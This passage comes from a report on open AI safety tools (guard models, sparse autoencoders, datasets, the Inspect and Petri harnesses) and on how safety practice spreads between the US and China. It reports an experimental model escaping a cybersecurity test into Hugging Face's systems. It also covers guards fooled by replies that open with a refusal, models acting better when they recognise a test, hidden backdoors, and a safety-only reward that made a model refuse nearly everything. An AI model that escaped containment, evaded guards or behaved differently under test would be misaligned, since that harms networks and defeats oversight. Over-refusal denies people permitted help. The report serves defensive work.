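# Open-source safety tools as a way to reach every AI developer

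## Open safety tools and the developers they might reach

An open safety tool is a program, trained model or dataset that anyone may download and use to help make AI systems safer or measure how safe they are. Most are made for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Companies, universities and government institutes publish them, usually free of charge, and a programmer in Hangzhou can in principle download the same file as one in Seattle. This makes the tools relevant to AI policy as well as engineering, because the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI systems and distrust each other. Developers in both countries can adopt a safety practice published as a file without a treaty between their governments.

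Four kinds of tool make up most of the field. A guard model is a classifier that reads a user's prompt or a system's reply and labels it safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is the best known. A sparse-autoencoder suite is a set of small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features, many of which people can interpret. The usual example is Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models. Safety datasets contain prompts, replies or labels for training and testing. IBM's AttaQ, for example, is a collection of questions that tend to draw harmful answers. The fourth kind is programs for red-teaming (testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave) and other evaluation. Nvidia's garak probes a model for weaknesses such as data leaks and jailbreaks, and Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, runs sets of tests and scores the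 results in a repeatable way.

Spisak, Greco and colleagues listed more than twenty such projects in a 2024 review of the field for the AI Alliance, an association of companies, universities and non-profits. They also surveyed the Alliance's member organisations and received 110 responses. On average, respondents rated safety at about 8 out of 10 as a concern for their applications. They most wanted better safety tests, followed by automated red-teaming and better guardrails, so there is demand for roughly what open safety tools supply. But most respondents were in the United States, followed by Europe, Brazil, South Korea, Australia, India and the United Arab Emirates, and China was not listed.

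### Degrees of openness

AI developers use the word "open" for quite different kinds of release. They can publish the code that trains and runs a model, the data it learned from, or its weights, which are the numerical parameters that determine its output. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes release as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that anyone may download under some licence. Most of what people call open-source AI falls between these extremes. Its developers usually publish the weights without the training data or code, as Hall noted in September 2026 in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. Other people can then run the model on their own machines and retrain it for new purposes, but they cannot check what it learned from or repeat the original training.

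The same holds for safety tools. A guard model is a trained model, and a user may receive its weights without the training examples that determine what it labels as harmful.

A model's licence can limit what people do with it after they download it. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Alibaba limited some versions of its 2024 model Qwen 2.5 to research, and that in December 2024 DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model. In 2025 both companies moved to standard permissive licences (Apache 2.0 for Qwen3, MIT for DeepSeek R1), which allow almost any use. The research group Epoch AI keeps a table of models that distinguishes between unrestricted weights, weights with restrictions on use, and "API access", where customers send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the model. A product line can move between these categories quickly. Epoch AI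 lists Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, as restricted, and its successor, released in January 2026, as unrestricted.

Some publishers also gate their downloads. Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website that hosts models and datasets), lets publishers require users to share contact details and wait for approval before downloading a file. Meta has gated Llama Guard this way. A gate is a small nuisance for most users, but it lets the publisher turn applicants away because of their employer or country, which a strictly open release does not allow.

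A developer may offer a model through its own services before releasing the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from October 2026, announced that the company's newest model was already available this way and promised the full weights by November 4. Until the weights are out, the developer can still monitor users, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. It loses this control after the release because copies may be running on private machines.

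### Who builds advanced models

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier at the end of 2026 as largely a contest between three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three keep their strongest models closed. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI also build models, and some American firms do publish weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Amazon released the weights of a much stronger model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026.

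China has far more developers near the top, and most of the prominent ones publish their models' weights. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance, MiniMax and StepFun all maintain model families. So does the food-delivery company Meituan, which, according to Gul, trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. American models tend to be closed and Chinese models open, but there are exceptions on both sides. Alibaba, for instance, offers some of its larger Qwen models only through an API.

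Three American companies could meet to agree on safety practices. This would be harder in China, where a dozen or more developers matter and, as Gul observes, strong models often come from companies that outsiders were not watching. A new company can use a published safety tool on the day it starts work, without an invitation. But a government can bind every developer in its territory with one rule, including those that would never have looked for a safety tool.

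Many small developers adapt somebody else's large model instead of training their own. Meinhardt and colleagues describe them as ranging from "bedroom tinkerers to large global firms". Increasingly, they start from Chinese models. In September 2025, models built on a Chinese base made up 63% of all new adapted models on Hugging Face. A year later, Hall reports, a Mozilla study found that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. Neither figure measures total use, because anyone can run a downloaded model privately and no central body keeps count.

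These small developers carry more responsibility for safety than their size suggests. A company that serves a closed model can run classifiers on the traffic and ban abusive users. A firm that hosts downloaded weights on its own servers has to provide such protections itself or go without, and it also decides which files and programs the model may access. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face whom Hall interviewed, argues that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model". A free guard model or test suite is most obviously useful to such a firm.

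### How large the gap is

The most recent general estimate comes from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on December 3. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first date on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. The strongest open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that the closed-model companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the gap larger.

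Other estimates are mostly longer. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models since January at four months. In a separate comparison by country, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Even for a single model, the estimated gap depends heavily on how it is measured. DeepSeek conceded a gap of three to six months in its technical paper on DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model and estimated a gap of about eight months.

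Part of the explanation may be that some tests are public and others are not. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another leading Chinese model, which Z.ai released that June. On a public benchmark of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private benchmark that CAISI wrote, which involves rewriting programs in a different programming language, the scores were 42% and 78%. Models can pick up the answers to public tests from their training data, and developers can tune for them, so a private test is the better guide. GLM-5.2's deficit against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 grew less, from 12 points on the public benchmark to 19 on the private one. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to an OpenAI model from December 2025, a lag of six months.

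For safety policy, skill at hacking matters more than general ability. The most quoted estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking is "four to seven months". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, published it in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months before. On "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end without help, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In its tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

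It would be a mistake to read this as a steady countdown. AISI made its comparison with closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had ever recorded, and it warned that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. The next test gave a mixed answer. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a range with a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, well beyond GLM-5.2's 11 but far short of the 28.5 that the strongest American models managed. In writing attacks on a web browser's code engine it never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. And yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts,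 four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. (The range had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route to the end.)

Downloadable models will probably match the best public closed model three to eight months after its release, though they may take longer to catch up in hacking after a sudden jump at the frontier.

### Why a rival's safety matters

Several kinds of harm from AI spread beyond the developer's country, so even a country that wants to stay ahead in AI may have an interest in helping a competitor with safety.

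An accident at one developer can affect developers in other countries. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face. Chinese developers had a stake in this too, because they distribute their models through that site. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 from there. According to Hall, when Hugging Face investigated the attack, safety restrictions stopped commercial American models from analysing some of the malicious code, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

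Misuse crosses borders even more easily. Anyone who downloads a model from Beijing can use it against a hospital in Ohio or a bank in Shanghai at little cost. AISI calculated that, at list prices, one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused to build working exploits as an agent, and that it answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. Users who host the weights can remove a model's refusals anyway. The choices a developer makes before release therefore affect people everywhere. In October 2026, for example, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The reduction may not last, because others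 can retrain the published weights, but it benefits American networks as much as Chinese ones.

Stealing a closed model's weights has similar consequences, because a thief who copies the files escapes the monitoring and account bans that the developer relies on. Poor security at one laboratory, in any country, can let criminals or another state obtain a dangerous model.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) compares sharing safety methods with China to the American practice of sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. Both sides in the nuclear case knew who would receive the technology, whereas nobody knows who will receive an open release. Some people also doubt that a safer rival is worth having if the same tools help it deploy AI faster.

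Governments can also negotiate. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and again in Washington that September, when AI safety was a likely subject. If they reach an agreement and keep to it, it could in principle impose duties on every developer in both countries. Publishing a safety tool doesn't require anyone's consent, but developers don't have to install it. Does publication bring safety practice to the American frontier companies, the Chinese developers and the thousands who adapt their models, and does it do so more reliably than negotiation?

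## How guard models, sparse autoencoders, datasets and test tools work

A safety practice can spread further through downloads when more of it fits into the downloaded file. A developer can have a guard model labelling text within an afternoon. But even a good sparse-autoencoder suite is of little direct use to anyone working on a different model from the one it was trained on.

### Guard models

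A guard model usually runs once before the main model answers and once after. It produces only a label, which the application can use to block the exchange, log it or pass it to a person.

Most later guards follow the pattern of Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which is the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, trained further on a single task. Each input contains, in order, an instruction to check either the user's messages or the AI system's, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions (the hazard taxonomy), the conversation, and the required answer format. The model generates either "safe" or "unsafe", and if unsafe, it lists the codes of the violated categories on the next line.

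A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as a score. The developer picks a threshold and flags everything that scores above it, as Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page explains for a later version. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful content but also causes more false alarms.

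Because the taxonomy is part of the input, an adopter can rewrite it without retraining the model. This works only if the model follows the categories in the prompt instead of the ones it memorised in training. To encourage this, Inan and colleagues deleted categories that the text did not violate from some training examples. In others, they deleted the violated category and changed the correct answer to "safe". They then tested the model on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and 0.872 when the prompt also included two to four examples of each category. OpenAI's own classifier scored 0.856. Llama Guard's gains were modest but required only a few extra paragraphs in the prompt.

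According to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documentation, Llama Guard 3 covers 14 categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and supports eight languages. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, also accepts images and runs on a single graphics processor (GPU). It handles text best in English, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* leaves adopters to test other languages.

Alibaba's Qwen team took the design further in 2025 with Qwen3Guard, which comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and supports 119 languages and dialects. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, added a third grade, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. An adopter can count controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The team identified controversial text by comparing models' labels rather than by asking people where they disagree. They split the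 training data in half and trained models on each half, adding extra safe examples for some and extra unsafe ones for others to make some more lenient. These models then labelled the other half. Any text on which the lenient and strict models disagreed became "controversial", so the grade marks text whose label would flip with a small change in the training mix.

The choice of mode strongly affects test results. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught, on a scale of 0 to 100. The 8-billion-parameter version scores 91.4 on the Aegis prompts in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. Zhao and colleagues report a headline average of 90.0 on English prompts by using the better mode for each test, which no adopter can do with live traffic. With strict mode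 on every test, the average is 86.2, slightly below the 87.0 of an older guard, PolyGuard-Qwen. The lead is much larger on Chinese prompts, at 85.1 against 68.4, although one of the three tests is the team's own collection on political topics.

#### Judging a reply while the model writes it

Chat services display a reply as the model produces it, so a guard model that waits for the full reply may flag something the user has already read. Qwen3Guard-Stream attaches two small classifiers to the last layer of a Qwen3 model. One grades the prompt, and the other grades the reply again at every new token. The system raises a flag only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial, which filters out momentary spikes.

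Training such a model requires knowing at which token a reply turns harmful. Zhao and colleagues cut each unsafe reply after every token, had several language models continue from that point, and graded the results with the ordinary Qwen3Guard. They marked the start of the harm at the first token where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text so far to be unsafe in itself. In about 86% of 813 test replies, the finished model first flagged harm in the sentence that human annotators had picked. Streaming lowered the F1 score by about two points compared with judging the complete reply.

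HaloGuard 2.0, from the American company Astroware AI, shows how such a guard can score well for the wrong reason. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, built 332 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt. The guard's first version classified both replies correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harmful part began. Nearly all harmful replies in its training data were harmful from the first token, so the guard had learned to classify the prompt and ignore the answer.

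The team then trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 new replies. Every safe reply had an unsafe counterpart, and about half of the unsafe ones began harmlessly. The released model averages the weights of the original guard and the retrained copy. It has the best benchmark score but loses some of the retrained copy's improvement. In an earlier round of the work, the averaged model detected the start of the harm in 47.6% of cases, compared with 72.6% for the retrained copy alone.

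#### The guards of 2026

Astroware released HaloGuard 1.0, an input guard that reads only prompts, in July 2026. *HaloGuard 1.0* (Sangameswaran, S and Lenin, 2026) describes a "constitution" of 46 policies, divided into 2,940 subcategories, from which language models generated the training data. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary. For example, a request for help with arson has a counterpart about investigating fires. On seven tests, the smaller version, which has 0.8 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of the harmful ones.

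Nvidia's guard model from June 2026, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model*, puts more weight on the adopter's own rules. It accepts a policy written in ordinary language, with lists of forbidden and permitted behaviour. In Nvidia's example, a question about supplements for lowering cholesterol is unsafe under the default categories but safe under a policy that permits general health advice. The model can also write out its reasoning before it gives a label, but this helps only sometimes. Reasoning raised the score under a game developer's policy from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered it under a film producer's from 0.86 to 0.73.

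The table gives average F1 scores on English tests, as Lenin and colleagues compiled them, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode.

| Guard | Parameters | Languages | What it judges | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | mainly English | prompt and complete reply | 75.9 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 119 | prompt and complete reply | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4 billion | 119 | prompt and reply in progress | 86.2 | 81.0 |
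| Nemotron 3.5 | 4 billion | 12 | prompt and complete reply | – | 80.2 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8 billion | 46 | prompt only | 90.9 | – |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | English | reply in progress | – | 83.6 |

HaloGuard 2.0's tie with a Qwen model ten times its size is less impressive because Lenin and colleagues generated part of the corrective data from their guard's mistakes on the same six tests and also chose its thresholds on them. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each test and scored the guard on the other half, it averaged 83.3. Of 3,107 errors by an intermediate version, they attributed 19.4% at least partly to wrong labels in the benchmark and 18.1% to a difference of policy. Gaps of a point or two between guards therefore mean little, but the gap between Llama Guard 4 and the newer models is too large for these problems to explain.

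#### Why most alarms are false

About half of the items in many guard benchmarks are harmful. The share is far smaller in a real service, so a larger proportion of a guard's flags are false. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. A guard that catches 90% of them raises 900 correct flags. If it also flags 2% of the 999,000 harmless exchanges, it raises 19,980 false ones. Of the 20,880 flags in total, about 4% are correct.

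In general, if p is the share of harmful exchanges, r the share of those that the guard catches and a its false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)a).

When harm is rare, this fraction depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Catching every harmful exchange rather than 90% would raise it only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%. Nvidia ran its guard on three collections of ordinary questions about images and documents, all presumably harmless, and the guard flagged 3%, 6% and 0.1% of them. The rate varies so much with the material that adopters have to measure it on their own users' traffic.

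A common remedy is to send flagged exchanges to a second checker. If a second guard had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 810 of the 900 correct flags and only about 400 of the false ones, so two thirds of the remaining flags would be correct. Real guards tend to misclassify the same borderline cases, such as questions from nurses about overdoses or from security engineers about exploits, so the improvement would be smaller. Developers could also block every flagged exchange, but in this example they would block 22 harmless exchanges for each harmful one.

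#### What the adopter of a guard must supply

The HaloGuard 2.0 download contains the weights, a default taxonomy and the input format. The model needs little computing power. On one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, it can monitor 64 replies at once, taking 0.37 milliseconds per token for each.

Whoever adopts a guard model has to supply the policy. Inan and colleagues offered their taxonomy as a sample because no standard existed. Someone still has to decide whether a medical question or an erotic story is acceptable in the product, write the rule down, set the threshold and handle the flags. Each language also needs separate testing, even if the guard model's developer lists it as supported. HaloGuard's multilingual version, for example, misses 4.6% of harmful replies in English and 22.2% in Hindi.

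A developer retraining a guard model needs labelled examples, but fewer than it would need to train one from scratch. Llama Guard trained on 20% of the ToxicChat training data did about as well as a plain Llama 2 model trained on all of it. Developers also have to maintain a guard after installing it, because users look for ways around it. An earlier HaloGuard model let harmful replies through if they opened with a sentence of refusal.

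### Sparse autoencoders

Guard models work on text, while a sparse autoencoder works on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. A single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning because the model stores many concepts as overlapping combinations of numbers. The autoencoder tries to separate these combinations.

Let x be the activation of one token at one layer, a vector of d numbers. The encoder turns it into a longer vector f, with m numbers called features:

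f = σ(Ex + b)

E is a matrix of m rows and d columns, b is a vector, and σ sets small values to zero. In the variant called JumpReLU, each feature has a learned threshold. A value above it passes through unchanged, and anything below becomes zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the features:

x̂ = Df + c

D is a matrix of d rows and m columns, and c is a vector. Each column of D is a direction in the model's internal space, and the rebuilt activation is a sum of those directions, weighted by the active features. Training adjusts E, D, b, c and the thresholds to minimise the loss

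L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. In the second, ‖f‖₀ counts the features that are not zero, and λ sets the price of each. Without this price, the autoencoder could spread information over thousands of features and nobody could read it. If λ is too high, only a handful of features stay active and the reconstruction loses much of what the model was using. (Older versions replace the count with the sum of the features' sizes, which is easier to optimise but also shrinks the useful values.)

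Training does not name the features. To interpret one, a researcher looks for what the passages that activate it most have in common, or asks a language model to do so. A feature that is active on attempts to obtain a password might then serve as a warning signal. Adding a feature's column of D to the model's activations, or subtracting it, can show whether the feature affects what the model writes. The labels are hypotheses, and some features have no obvious meaning.

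The latest version of Google's suite covers the Gemma 3 models in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on every layer and sub-layer. They also trained skip-transcoders, which predict a sub-layer's output from its input, so a researcher can follow a computation as well as a stored state. Other networks in the suite span several layers. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, the new suite uses Matryoshka training, in which smaller sets of features nested inside the full set must each rebuild the activation on their own. This discourages the autoencoder from splitting a broad concept into fragments.

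Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that every autoencoder for a base model has a counterpart for the chat version, whose refusals and jailbreaks safety researchers usually want to study. The release includes a tutorial and an online demonstration for viewing features without installing anything. Programmers can also load individual files with SAELens, an open library, as Google's *Gemma Scope 2* download page explains. The announcement also notes that the team has since given basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, so adopters may not get a similar suite for each new model.

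Researchers who study Gemma 3 can download trained autoencoders, so most of the expensive work is already done. They still need a GPU that can run the chosen Gemma model, and someone who can tell a meaningful feature from a coincidence. Developers of other models can't reuse these autoencoders, because the columns of D are directions in Gemma's internal space and have no meaning in a DeepSeek or Qwen model. Even the length of x may differ. These developers have to run their own model over a large body of text, save the activations, train new autoencoders at each layer of interest and interpret the new features. If a layer has 2,560 numbers and the autoencoder has 16,384 features, the two matrices alone hold about 84 million values for one layer at one setting of λ. The whole Gemma Scope suite took about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters, according to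 Endigest, a service that summarises company blogs. A developer could study just a few layers, which would take a small fraction of that. It could also reuse the method and the code, and practise on Gemma Scope.

### Safety datasets

To train Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took human-written prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had one of Meta's own models write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's expert red team then labeled each prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe and assigned it a category, which produced 13,997 labeled pairs. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 prompts about planning crimes, 166 about illegal weapons and 89 about self-harm.

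Qwen3Guard's training data holds more than 1.19 million samples, too many to label by hand. Zhao and colleagues had language models write prompts around keywords for each kind of harm and paired dangerous requests with innocent ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. Models with safety training rarely write harmful replies, so the team generated these with models that lacked it. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, and their votes reached an F1 above 0.9 on a sample that people had also labelled. The team used machine translation to add 15 more languages. This method is cheap, but the labels reflect the voting models' standard of harm, and any guard trained on them learns that standard too.

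Small labelling decisions can make a guard model miss much more harm. While developing HaloGuard 2.0, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe to reduce false alarms. The false-alarm rate halved, but the share of harm caught fell by 17 percentage points because the guard had begun to treat whole topics as safe. The team then paired every safe reply with an unsafe one on the same subject.

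To train a guard, a developer shows the model each text, compares its predicted label with the recorded one and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The computing is affordable. HaloGuard 2.0's two rounds of training took less than six hours on two H100 chips. Most of the effort went into writing and checking more than half a million examples.

A dataset can also help train the main model itself. Zhao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, an open collection. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt, and the team kept only the prompts that drew both safe and unsafe replies, since the model could learn nothing from the others. Qwen3Guard then rated new replies.

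In the simplest scheme, a reply earned 1 point if the guard judged both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The model learned to refuse nearly everything. The second scheme added another model that gives each reply a helpfulness score, h. A helpful and safe answer earned h, a refusal earned the lower of h and −5, and an unsafe answer earned the lower of h and −10. Training with this scheme produced Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. The table shows percentages for the mode in which the model answers without reasoning first.

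| Version | Safe, according to a large Qwen model | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Reward for safety alone | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Reward for safety and helpfulness | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 |

Zhao and colleagues sensibly kept Qwen3Guard out of the final scoring, because a model can learn to write responses that score well with the guard used to train it. The two judges they used instead differ by almost 12 points on the finished model, so its exact level of safety is uncertain, but both show a large improvement. The training also lowered the model's score in reasoning mode on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, from 55.9 to 51.2.

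A dataset contains texts, labels and, if the publisher is careful, the labelling rules. The adopter has to supply a model, staff who know how to train it, and computing time. Someone should also read a sample of the labels before training starts, since the original labellers may have applied different standards from the adopter's. For reinforcement learning, the adopter also needs a measure of helpfulness, because a model trained without one may refuse almost every request.

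### Test harnesses and automated auditors

An evaluation harness is software for testing AI systems that keeps the questions, the method of getting answers and the marking separate, so that a developer can change one without changing the others. In Inspect, the British government's open-source harness, a task consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Each entry in the dataset has an input and, usually, a target, which may be the right answer or a description of good behaviour. The solver gets the model's response, for example by sending a single question, asking the model to criticise its own draft, or letting it use tools for many steps inside an isolated environment. The scorer compares the response with the target by matching text, running a program or using another model to grade it.

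The user chooses which model to test at the start of a run, so the same task can test a closed model over the internet or an open-weight model on a local machine. Inspect records every exchange in a log. Laboratories in Shanghai and London can run the same test and, if their scores differ, compare the logs line by line to find the reason. They need to use the same solver, time limit and judging model as well as the same questions, because changing any of these can change the result.

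A harness of this kind tests what its developers thought of in advance, whereas Petri, which Anthropic published in October 2025, explores more freely. The user describes a situation in plain language, such as the model working at a company and finding evidence of fraud. An "auditor" model then plays the other parts, inventing users, messages and tool output, and adjusts its approach over many turns as the target responds. Afterwards, Petri scores and summarises the target's behaviour. Anthropic says a researcher can test a new hypothesis this way with only minutes of hands-on work. Designing such a scenario by hand and reading all the transcripts could take days.

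Petri's weak point is realism, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced measures against this in January, along with 70 new scenarios. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that version 3.0 followed in May and made the auditor and the target separate components. An add-on called Dish runs the target with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in a real product. Anthropic has also connected Petri to Bloom, another of its open tools, which examines one chosen behaviour in depth. It has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI.

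Test tools are far easier to move between models than autoencoders, because they only need a way to send text to the target and receive its answers. The download includes the software, ready-made tasks or scenarios, and default scoring rules. Running an audit costs money because it uses the target, an auditor model and usually a judging model over long conversations. The auditor also has to be capable enough to keep up a convincing deception, which may mean paying for a leading closed model. Someone then has to read some of the transcripts to check whether the scores are fair, and write new scenarios for risks specific to the product. The developer also has to decide which results would delay a release, and the tools can't enforce that decision.

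## Four views on how safety practice reaches a rival

A test suite cannot stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, so the value of publishing one depends on what makes a rival act safely. People who write about the United States and China disagree about that. Some would publish safety tools for anyone to use, some would put commitments between governments first, and some would keep part of the technology at home. Chinese officials and some scientists in several countries describe AI safety as a common good. In the official Chinese version, each country applies it under its own laws. Several of the writers below hold more than one of these views.

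### Publish the tools

Publishing a safety tool requires very little from anyone. A treaty requires two governments to want the same thing at the same time, and a joint research project requires each side to accept the other's staff. A publisher can release a guard model without either kind of agreement, and without deciding which developers deserve it.

Hedlin applies this reasoning to open-weight models. The United States has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity and a large pool of researchers, so Hedlin considers it better able than China to develop ways of removing dangerous skills from a model before release and building guardrails that users cannot easily strip out. American companies could then spread these methods quickly by releasing models that contain them. If they stop releasing open-weight models, other countries will use Chinese ones instead. Hedlin wants the US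 government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety.

Publishing a tool also eases the problem of trust, because the recipient can inspect it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, discuss joint work on verification mechanisms, which are technical procedures for checking another party's claims about its AI, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. Because either partner could hide a backdoor in the verification software and later use it to fake compliance, the researchers suggest developing the software in the open and offering large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

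Cryptography offers a precedent. In 1997 the American standards agency NIST invited anyone in the world to propose a new encryption standard. It let the competitors attack one another's designs in public, then chose the work of two Belgians. Banks everywhere now rely on that design, the Advanced Encryption Standard. Intelligence agencies have tried to weaken other encryption standards from inside the committees that write them, so users have good reason to prefer designs that outsiders have examined.

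Inspection is less of a safeguard for trained models than for code. A programmer in Beijing can read the code of a test harness, but nobody can find a hidden trigger by reading a guard model's billions of weights. A suspicious adopter has to test the guard heavily or train another one on data it has checked.

### Negotiate first

Critics of relying on publication put commitments first, because a better classifier will not dissuade a company or government that expects to gain by cutting corners on safety.

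Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, make the case for a deal between the American and Chinese governments. They argue that China has more than enough skilled engineers to build very powerful AI and mainly lacks computing power. American export controls on chips slow China down but won't stop it. The United States can't count on staying far ahead by building ever larger models either, because each tenfold increase in computing power brings much less than a tenfold improvement. Both countries will therefore have systems that could help an attacker make a pathogen or that people could lose control of. How carefully China handles its systems will depend partly on what its leaders fear. If they believe Washington means to use AI to undermine their rule, they may skimp on safety to catch up, or do something worse.

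Brundage and Werner propose reassuring Beijing on that point and agreeing on commitments that each side can verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They cite as a model the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests. They also want the US government to pay for fixing flaws in open-source software on a large scale, partly as a sign of good faith. So they would publish some things too, but to support an agreement rather than replace it.

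Karson Elmgren, writing for the American research organisation RAND, is more cautious about what to discuss. His commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends that the two countries mostly leave technical work aside and discuss how to manage risk. They could compare their risk-management frameworks, or agree on "red lines", levels of dangerous ability or behaviour that call for greater concern. They could also discuss "if-then commitments", promises to take a given precaution once a model reaches a given level of ability. Such talks reveal few technical secrets. The United States might even learn more than it teaches. When Elmgren wrote, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still debating how to design such a scheme.

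Elmgren's other reason for talking now is that experts who already know each other can cooperate faster when something goes wrong. The meetings needn't produce anything ambitious. China had no single official safety institute in early 2025, but this was no obstacle because several Chinese institutions did similar work.

None of this rules out publication. A government can post an incident-reporting form on a website just as a company can post a classifier. Negotiation can add a promise to use the form and a way to notice when the other side stops. Judging whether governments have kept such promises requires looking at the record of the talks since 2024.

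### Hold some tools back

The same RAND commentary contains an argument against sharing safety technology freely. Much of this technology is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for purposes other than safety, and Elmgren distinguishes several ways this can happen.

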